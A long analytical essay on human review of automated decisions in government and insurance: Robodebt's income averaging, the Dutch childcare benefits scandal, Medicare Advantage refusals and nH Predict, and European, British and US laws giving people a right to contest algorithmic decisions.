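Overrides look better when the task is to catch a mistake. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a statistical model that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so it showed scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions.

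The staff followed the score less often when it was wrong than when it was right, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had listened to the caller and could look at the family's records, so a badly wrong score probably clashed with what they knew. The study used the corrected score as its standard, so it shows that people can notice a broken calculation but does not show that their final decisions protected more children.

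Roche was making this kind of check when he asked Allen whether the instrument could be wrong. The hotline staff may have differed from most of the bail judges in that the staff were catching large errors, while the judges were trying to improve on a score that was working as intended. If so, a reviewer should be quicker to override a score when she can name a specific fact that it omits or misrecords than when she just has a different feeling about the person.

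### Rearrest is the wrong measure of mercy

All of these studies evaluate a decision by what the person did next, but researchers can observe only part of that. The police never learn of many crimes, and arrests rise where there are more officers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies that use missed court dates, which courts record regardless of local policing.

Better records would still leave out most of the reasons for clemency. A person's chance of rearrest does not determine whether their sentence is fair. Even a moderate chance does not make it fair to keep a blind man in prison until he is 75. Someone might agree with every number in Alexander's file and still think his sentence had become excessive. If a panel released him and the police later arrested him for possessing drugs, a researcher would record the release as an error, but would record no error if the panel kept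 him in prison and he died there.

How much this matters depends on what the decision-maker is legally required to consider. The judges in Kleinberg's study could consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so it is reasonable to evaluate them on their predictions. Louisiana's parole committee also has a largely predictive job, since it must find a reasonable probability that the prisoner will obey the law. Given the evidence from bail, the committee has good reason to take a well-tested score seriously and to ask members for specific reasons when they depart from it. The Board of Pardons, however, has to consider whether the punishment is still justified, which studies of rearrests cannot determine. Alexander's case now needs four votes from the board and Landry's signature.

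## Welfare debts and insurance refusals: appeals that do not change the system

An appeal can correct one person's case without changing the system that mishandled it. In Australia, a tribunal repeatedly ruled against the welfare department's way of calculating debts, but the department kept using that method. When Dutch parents appealed the loss of their childcare benefit, judges for years upheld the rule that drove many of those parents into debt. American health insurers reverse most refusals that patients challenge, but patients challenge only about one in nine.

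### Dividing a year by 26

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some dating back to 2010–11. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave a total for the year. The department estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing that total by 26, a method known as income averaging.

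Ben Marsh is an invented warehouse worker, and his benefit rules are simplified. The benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100. Marsh earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. He truthfully reports that he is earning nothing.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
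|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while working | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid Marsh by $5,850, although he owes nothing. Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it produces large errors for casual and seasonal workers, who are also the people most likely to move on and off benefits.

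Marsh could clear the debt with his old payslips, if he still had them. But a letter sent in 2016 might concern his income in 2010, and his employer might have closed. If he couldn't prove what he had earned each fortnight, the averaged figure stood. The Post Office put the same burden on sub-postmasters when Horizon showed a shortfall.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. In the preface to her report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology".

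### Rulings that nobody had to follow

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could review the facts and replace the department's decision. According to Shorten's *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the tribunal made a series of decisions from 2016 that questioned the legal basis for averaging. The best known include those of Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal who ruled against the method in 2017.

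The department cancelled or recalculated the debts of the people who had won and continued to average everyone else's income. The honest responses would have been to accept Carney's reasoning and stop averaging, or to appeal to a higher tier of the tribunal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

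This was possible because the tribunal heard first appeals in private and generally did not publish the results, whereas a second-tier appeal would have made the cases public. The department also had a financial incentive to keep them private. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. Losing one case therefore cost the department about $2,000, but a public ruling could have ended the whole scheme.

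The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key tribunal decision or legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. She said a branch of 400 people could not possibly read all 13,000 decisions that the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, or fewer than one a week. Her staff had other work, and many of the decisions had nothing to do with averaging, but somebody only had to record why the department had lost each case and notice that the same reason kept coming up.

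Court challenges also nearly failed to change the system. Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, but the department reduced her debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method. A second case, for Deanna Amato, succeeded in November 2019 when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. That month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme had faced heavy public criticism since the end of 2016.

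Settlements and waivers usually help the applicant, so it would be wrong to forbid them. Nora Pell would drop her appeal in exchange for a flat. But if her city can end any promising challenge by giving the challenger what she wants, it never has to defend its formula. The city could still settle with her if it also had to publish the reason and search for other tenants with the same complaint.

### What Robodebt cost

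On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge, Jonathan Beach, approved a further settlement for Robodebt victims. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. This is in addition to $112 million from an earlier agreement. Lawyers reopened the matter because that agreement took no account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered.

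SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, over three times the amount it wrongly recovered. Some people went without food to pay debts they did not owe, and several took their own lives.

Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations aim to stop officials ignoring tribunal decisions. Another, listed in The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, calls for a legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path for people to seek review. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Two years after the report, the Australian Council of Social Service complained that the government had not carried them all out, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*.

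A clearer path to review would not have been enough, since Carney's applicants reached a tribunal and won. In October 2024 Australia replaced that tribunal with a new one, which has a special panel for cases that raise wider issues. The panel should help, because a department will find it harder to dismiss a considered ruling as one member's opinion. But the ruling will help people who never appealed only if someone in the department has the job of applying it to them.

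### The Dutch model and the Dutch rule

Australia's tribunal understood the problem but lacked the power to fix it. The highest Dutch court for benefit cases had that power but sided with the agency until 2019.

Working Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards childcare. The government pays it in advance, parents pay the rest, and officials settle the final amount after the year ends. The tax authority ran the system until the scandal broke. Its treatment of parents caused two kinds of harm, which accounts of the scandal often do not distinguish.

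The first concerns whom officials chose to investigate. In 2013 the tax authority introduced a risk model that did use machine learning. It learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. For part of the time it was in use, the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority found to be unlawful discrimination. A low income could also raise the score.

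The second harm came from how the tax authority recovered money after a check. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000. She should pay the other €2,000, but can prove she paid only €1,500. A proportional rule would treat her as having paid €11,500 of the bill and reduce her benefit to match, so she would repay about €417. The tax authority instead held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit. It would reclaim all €10,000, which is 24 times as much. Officials also marked some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and those parents generally could not get a normal repayment plan.

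The biased model and the all-or-nothing rule needed separate fixes. If the tax authority had kept the model but used a proportional rule, parents without Dutch nationality would still have faced more checks than others, which is wrong in itself, but a missing receipt would have cost them only hundreds of euros. Picking families at random would have treated nationalities more equally, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families over small mistakes.

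Officials also did a lot of damage without the model. In some investigations they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of the parents who used it, without looking at each family. The government now tests whether officials treated a parent with bias by asking whether they did any of five things. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July, lists them:

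- They stopped the benefit without an individual assessment.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They ran a zero-tolerance investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Officials can do all five to a family that no algorithm selected, so the number of recognised victims doesn't measure how many families suffered because of the model.

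### A court that changed its reading

A hardship clause lets an official depart from a rule when applying it would be grossly unfair. Dutch benefits law had no such clause that could help these parents. An ordinary appeal was little use to a mother with €500 of missing receipts, because the tax authority had applied the rule as the courts then understood it. Her position was like that of Nora Pell, whose eviction was real, except that the penalty could be tens of thousands of euros over several years.

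The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It then decided that the tax authority could award benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid and could weigh the consequences before reclaiming money. The court had previously said the law did not allow this, and Parliament had not changed the relevant wording. This suggests that parents could have had relief years earlier without a hardship clause.

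In November 2021 the Council of State published a review of its own rulings. It acknowledged that it had held to the strict interpretation for too long, and its chairman apologised to the parents. Judges rarely do this, and the court deserves credit for it. The review also shows that independence is a limited safeguard. The court did not work for the tax authority and had no money at stake, but it read the statute so strictly that each new appeal added to the precedent against the parents.

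Successful appeals didn't always help other parents. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled for a parent whose benefit was stopped while officials investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, advised it in a memo to compensate the affected parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress for the parents.

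Since 2020 the law has contained a hardship clause, and it also requires officials to consider whether a decision would affect a parent disproportionately. Two ministry notes from late 2024, listed by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, propose changing the clause. A 2025 bill, described in an explanatory memorandum on 1848.nl, contains further measures to resolve distressing cases and reduce the number of repayment demands.

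Other changes are more modest. In a second letter, sent three days after the first, the Dutch Ministry of Finance told parliament that people whose savings are tied up in their homes can now get a longer repayment plan. Officials also use data from childcare providers to correct payments during the year, before a large debt builds up. In a group of just over 100 people where they could isolate the effect, the corrected payments matched the final figures. But the ministry, citing technical difficulties and other priorities, dropped plans to test a "cautious advance", which would have let people take 80 percent of their estimated benefit to reduce the risk of having to repay some later.

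According to the same letter, the system still produces many large repayment demands, and no major reform will come soon. A hardship clause can give someone relief from such a demand, but only if she knows about it and asks. Setting the advance correctly would also help people who never ask.

### Compensation in 2026

Parents had to apply to be recognised as victims. Staff first gave each application a quick test, and a parent who passed received €30,000. Staff then made a full assessment, whatever the result of the quick test. By the end of 2025 they had assessed all the applications, more than 69,000 in total, according to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of written answers from March, reports that the government has recognised 43,753 parents as victims and that the average payment after a full assessment is about €40,400.

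The quick test missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised, about a third of all recognised victims. Nobody would have learned this if the full assessment had been available only on request. Nearly 14,000 parents objected to a refusal after the full assessment. By March 2026 their objections had led to only 92 more recognitions, though thousands of objections of all kinds were still open. Either the full assessment was much more accurate than the quick test, or the people deciding objections were reluctant to disagree with it. A sceptical parent might suspect reluctance, because the state secretary appoints the members of the committee that advises on objections.

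In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the government had wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. NRC relied on seven sources close to the assessments and on internal emails and memos, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the figure is right, nearly half of the parents recognised as victims did not qualify.

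Much of the dispute concerns whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. Staff recognised some parents as victims because the authority could not show that it had, but postal records now suggest that it wrote to many of them. In her letter of 3 July, Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the records show only that someone sent a standard letter, not how the parent responded, and that a parent can be a victim for several reasons at once. Her argument is a good reason not to accept the figure of 20,000, but it doesn't show that the true figure is small. Palmen has ruled out repeating the assessments, which by her own account is the only way to find out. She has promised that parents will not have to repay anything.

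Her decision is still defensible, because demanding €30,000 back from thousands of families based on administrative records would look a lot like the original scandal. But NRC's sources said that the number of wrongly recognised parents delayed help for other victims.

Delays are now the main problem. Parents who lost more than the basic payment covers, for example by having to sell a home, can claim further damages. More than 20,000 had done so by June 2026, and the government expects about 26,000. One route is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where parents tell their story and staff work out an amount. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete at least 675. At that pace, the roughly 7,250 cases waiting in early July would take two years.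 The government also has an online route that can produce an offer within a month, but four in five parents choose SGH. This may well be because they want to be heard after officials refused to listen to them.

The cabinet wants to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027, but by October 2026 it was expected to miss that target. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that another year would cost about €200 million. The government had spent €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including about €1.7 billion on basic compensation. It has budgeted €11.3 billion in total, or around €258,000 per recognised parent, although this also covers debt relief, help for children and administration.

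Judges have not been able to make the compensation agency decide cases faster. By the end of 2025 they had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79 percent). The agency can be charged a penalty payment for missing a deadline, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Fines may have little effect on an agency that spends public money, and an agency without enough staff cannot comply with every order.

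The list of victims may also grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother. The court found that the state could have foreseen that years of repayment demands would harm them (van Arendonk 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The ruling is interim and concerns a single family. Three members of parliament have already asked the government about it (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

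### Asking an insurer first

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. More than half of its members are covered through Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member. The insurer keeps what it doesn't spend, within limits, so it gains when it refuses expensive care. It also has a legitimate reason to screen for unnecessary treatment, which wastes public money and can hurt patients.

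Many treatments need prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives them. The doctor sends a request with medical records, which the insurer's staff or software check against the criteria for that treatment. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it refuses again, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Later appeals can go to a judge. The automatic review is a good design, but it helps only if the patient or doctor asked the insurer to reconsider its first refusal.

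Nursing-home care after a hospital stay works differently, because the insurer usually approves a short period and then decides when to stop paying. The patient gets about two days' notice and can request a fast review from an outside organisation. If she wins, the insurer must keep paying, but it can issue another notice soon afterwards, and she must appeal again. Her first win does little to constrain the insurer's later decisions, just as Carney's rulings did little to constrain the Australian department.

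### The allegations about nH Predict

The best-known dispute over algorithms in these refusals concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient with records of millions of earlier patients and predicts how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. The dispute is over what staff did with these predictions.

In 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing-home care after less than three weeks, and his family says they spent about $150,000 on his care before he died. The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and knew that the tool was often wrong. The health news site STAT had reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within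 3 percent of the predicted length, and later within 1 percent. If that is true, the employees who signed the decisions had little room to override the tool.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff, doctors and families plan the care a patient will need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

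In October 2024, a Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022, while it was automating more of its reviews. The timing is suspicious, but the company could also have tightened its criteria or trained its reviewers to be stricter. Proving that an algorithm caused the increase would require internal records showing which of its recommendations staff saw and how often they departed from them.

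The lawsuit also claims that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because patients win about nine in ten appeals against its refusals. But it also says that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, which makes the 90 percent figure almost useless as a measure of error.

### Why winning appeals says little about the rest

KFF, a health policy research organisation, analyses the figures that Medicare Advantage insurers report to the government. For 2024 it counted about 53 million prior authorization decisions. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent, up from 6.4 percent in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers reversed about 81 percent of the appealed refusals, at least in part.

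The 81 percent reversal rate covers only the refusals that patients appealed. People choose whether to appeal, and that choice is probably related to how good their case is, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be very different. At these rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals and 93 reversals. Those figures would result if 150 of the refusals were wrong and 62 percent of the wrongly refused patients appealed, while almost nobody else did. They would also result if 800 were wrong and only 12 percent of the wrongly refused patients appealed.

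Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent. It would be 9 percent if every wrongly refused patient appealed and won, and 98 percent if every unchallenged refusal was wrong. The figures in the lawsuit allow a wider range, from 0.2 to nearly 100 percent.

The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that were wrong is probably well below 81 percent, because busy doctors focus on appeals they expect to win. But people also give up good cases. They may be too ill to fight, not understand the letter, or pay for the treatment themselves. Only a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, could narrow the range much. When the health department's inspector general checked such a sample from 2019, 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

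Even a 13 percent error rate would be a serious problem at this scale. If that rate still applied in 2024, insurers wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests that year. Appeals reversed about 380,000 refusals, some of which may not have been errors. The figures also leave out patients whose doctors never requested a treatment because they expected the insurer to refuse it.

Insurers say the reversal rate is high because many first requests lack the necessary documents, which doctors then supply on appeal. If one reviewer refuses a scan because the file contains no examination notes, and a colleague approves it a week later once the notes have arrived, neither has misjudged the file. This must be true of many cases, so a reversal alone does not prove bad faith.

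If missing papers explain most reversals, then many of the patients in the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed probably also needed the treatment and had incomplete files. The insurer could ask for the notes before refusing. Dutch officials now have to count their failure to ask parents for missing information as a sign of bias. An insurer that recorded the reason for every reversal would also soon know which documents doctors tend to leave out and could change the request form.

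### New rules for insurers

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow the coverage criteria of traditional Medicare, which the government runs. A doctor or another suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Guidance from the same year says that an algorithm may assist with a decision, but that the insurer must base the decision on the individual patient's circumstances. An insurer therefore can't lawfully end someone's nursing-home care just because a tool predicted that she would be ready to leave by a certain date.

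In April 2025 the government made it harder for insurers to withdraw approval for a hospital admission. It also confirmed that patients can appeal decisions made while they are still receiving care. Some insurers had treated these decisions as payment disputes with the hospital. The government had also proposed safeguards for AI but left them out of the final rule.

Since January 2026, insurers have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and ordinary ones within seven days. They must also give a specific reason for each refusal, which makes an appeal easier to write, and publish their refusal and reversal rates every year. The published rates are of limited use because an insurer can combine all its treatments into one figure. An insurer that approves nearly every scan but refuses a third of nursing-home stays can still report a low overall refusal rate.

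Several states have gone further on AI. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, not an algorithm, to make any refusal on medical grounds. Texas restricted automated refusals from September 2025, and an Arizona law from July 2026 requires a medical director to review refusals individually. These laws mostly protect people insured outside Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state regulation of those plans. They also tend to regulate who makes the refusal, so an insurer can comply by having a doctor sign it. It is harder to write a statute that ensures the doctor has the time and freedom to disagree with the software.

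In January 2026 the federal government began a trial of prior authorization for certain treatments in traditional Medicare. In six states, technology companies use AI to help screen the requests. A clinician has to make each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money their refusals save. The government says it will also judge the companies on quality, and it can penalise them for poor decisions. They still have a financial stake in refusing requests, which is the conflict of interest that critics already see in Medicare Advantage.

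None of these rules requires an insurer that loses an appeal to look for other patients it refused for the same reason, even after 100 reversals over one type of scan.

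## Legal rights to human review, and appeals against online platforms

People in the European Union can ask for human intervention when a computer alone makes certain serious decisions about them. People in Britain have a similar right, and rules in California and Colorado are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Several of these laws require a reviewer who can change the result. None of them specifies what that reviewer should do when the data was right and the system worked as designed, but the result still doesn't fit the person.

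The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who may ask | Must the reviewer be able to change the result? | Are reasons owed? | Errors or exceptions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 (in force) | People facing a serious, fully automated decision based on a contract or their consent | Yes, according to regulators | Yes, on request | Either, with no test for exceptions |
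| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Nobody; it is a duty on companies | Yes | No | Either |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (formally in force) | People harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system | No review required | Yes, on request | Neither |
| EU Platform Work Directive (national laws due 2 December 2026) | People who work through platforms | Yes | Yes, in writing | Review of any major decision, but a duty to correct only breaches of rights |
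| UK data act of 2025 (in force) | People facing a serious decision with no meaningful human involvement | Not stated | Information about the decision | Either, with no test for exceptions |
| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Customers, workers and job applicants of larger businesses | Yes, where the business offers an appeal | Yes, on request | Either, with no test for exceptions |
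| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | People refused or given much worse terms | Yes | Yes, within 30 days | Both, if review is commercially reasonable |
| US federal agency memo (in force) | People affected by high-impact AI | Not stated | No | "Negative impacts", with no test |

### The European right and its proposed amendment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has barred organisations from making decisions solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Exceptions apply when a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In contract and consent cases, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards, which may differ from these.

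Article 22 covers simple formulas as well as machine learning. European data protection regulators advise that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. If Nora Pell had this right, she could send in the police reports about her husband. But a reviewer who read them carefully and still deducted the 15 points would probably have complied, because the article has no test for when a correct result should be set aside.

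In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what explanation people are owed for an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that people refused in this way must be told, in terms they can understand, how the system used their data to reach its result. Giving them the formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result, which is probably the most useful thing to know when deciding whether to appeal.

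In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the new version would drop the statement that people have a right not to be subject to automated decisions and only list the conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi objects that this would make automated decisions normal in areas such as employment and public administration.

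People could still ask for a human to review a decision afterwards, which makes the proposal less drastic. But the present wording can force a company to involve a person in every case, while the new wording would make human involvement depend more on people complaining, which few do, as the insurance figures showed.

National governments have softened the proposal. Their first compromise text, in March, appeared to remove the redesign of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), seems to restore the language of a right but keep the clarification about contracts. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their position on 21 October. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament will probably settle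 its position in February 2027. The two sides then have to negotiate, and the original Article 22 applies until they finish.

### Two signatures in Kraków

Because Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, a company can try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this tactic in cases that drivers from Britain and Portugal brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

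Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that a specialist team in Kraków investigated such cases and that two members had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021, a lower court accepted that this meant humans had made the decisions.

The appeal court asked what the two employees had done. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court concluded that the human part of the process was little more than "purely symbolic". By this reasoning, a second reviewer adds nothing if neither reviewer knows enough to disagree with the software. The court also in effect required Uber to prove that its staff had done real work, which is fair because only Uber had the records.

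The Ola case concerned less dramatic decisions. Ola's system gave each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and the court held that Ola had to explain how it used them to allocate work. A driver who gets slightly worse rides every day may never receive a decision he can appeal, although over a year he might lose as much as someone suspended for a month.

The drivers mostly won information, which can help them challenge a dismissal but doesn't restore their accounts. The court rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully.

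Drivers began these cases by asking for their data, and the Digital Omnibus would also affect that right. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that argues the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. The proposal would let an organisation refuse a request from someone who abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber argued in Amsterdam that the drivers wanted their data for other purposes, and lost. The examples of abuse in the June draft are narrower, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. A driver who wants to know why he was dismissed should not fall into that category, but companies could argue that the general wording covers him.

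### When the score comes from someone else

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in outline, but would not reveal how it weighted different facts. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender had refused the loan.

The Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the court that referred the case, a poor score led banks in Germany to refuse a loan application almost every time.

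The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender would not have one. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have to. The court closed this gap by looking at who settles the outcome in practice. That approach would have been useful to Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant sentenced with the help of a secret risk score, but the GDPR does not cover criminal courts.

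The ruling is less helpful to someone who needs an exception. An employee of the agency can correct the data or recalculate the score, but cannot approve a loan. Suppose a self-employed builder has a low score because he missed payments during cancer treatment. The agency may reasonably tell him that the missed payments are real. Only the lender can decide that they are weak evidence of whether he will repay a loan now. If its loan officers have the power to decide this but almost never use it, each institution can send him back to the other.

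The court also did not say how much reliance on a score is too much. A lender that approves one in 20 low-scoring applicants may be using real judgment after reading each whole file, or it could be choosing them at random to make its process look human.

### Override powers without a right to ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits and disregard, override or reverse their output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

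This gives the overseer power, but it gives the applicant no right to call on her. An official could have a working override button and never hear from the person who needs it. (Whether overseers use such buttons well is a separate problem, as the bail studies showed.)

Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. Cooley reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main high-risk rules will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027.

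Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a high-risk system's output ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It belongs to a different chapter of the Act, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the rules defining high-risk systems are among those postponed. A company could plausibly argue that nobody can use Article 86 until December 2027, and a court would have to settle this.

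Even then, Pell could not use either article, because the Act does not cover a system that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as her city's points formula. This limit makes sense for a law about AI, but a bad formula, such as Robodebt's, can do as much damage as a bad model.

The Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, is the most demanding of the European laws. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. Staff who oversee the automated systems must have authority to override them, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. That protects them from some of the pressure that Connecticut's governor put on the state's pardon board.

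If the decision breached the worker's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or dropping it. The Australian welfare department had no such duty when it kept losing appeals over income averaging.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a government misses that deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

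### Britain allows more automation

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and its new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate serious decisions in most cases without needing a contract, a specific law or consent. The stricter limits remain only for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

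In return, the organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Britain has already made much of the change that EDRi fears in Europe, though people can still ask for a human to intervene after the decision.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". That should include decisions where a clerk approves every score without looking, as in Amsterdam. But ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count, so a government could accept fairly minimal review. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because it came after the UK had left the EU.

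### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 that businesses already using automated decisions must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business lets technology replace or largely replace human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business can avoid the rules by having a person make the decision, but that person must know how to interpret the technology's output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the result. The Kraków team might well not have met these requirements either.

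A business that does automate such decisions must normally let people opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For hiring, admissions and the allocation of work, it can also avoid offering an opt-out by showing that the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A rejected job applicant may therefore have no right to opt out or appeal. This gap is strange because, as Cen and Raghavan argued, a system's average accuracy does not guarantee that its decision about her is accurate.

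Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never enforced it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing anti-discrimination laws instead.

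The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines human review unusually well. The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must also consider relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not "default to the system output".

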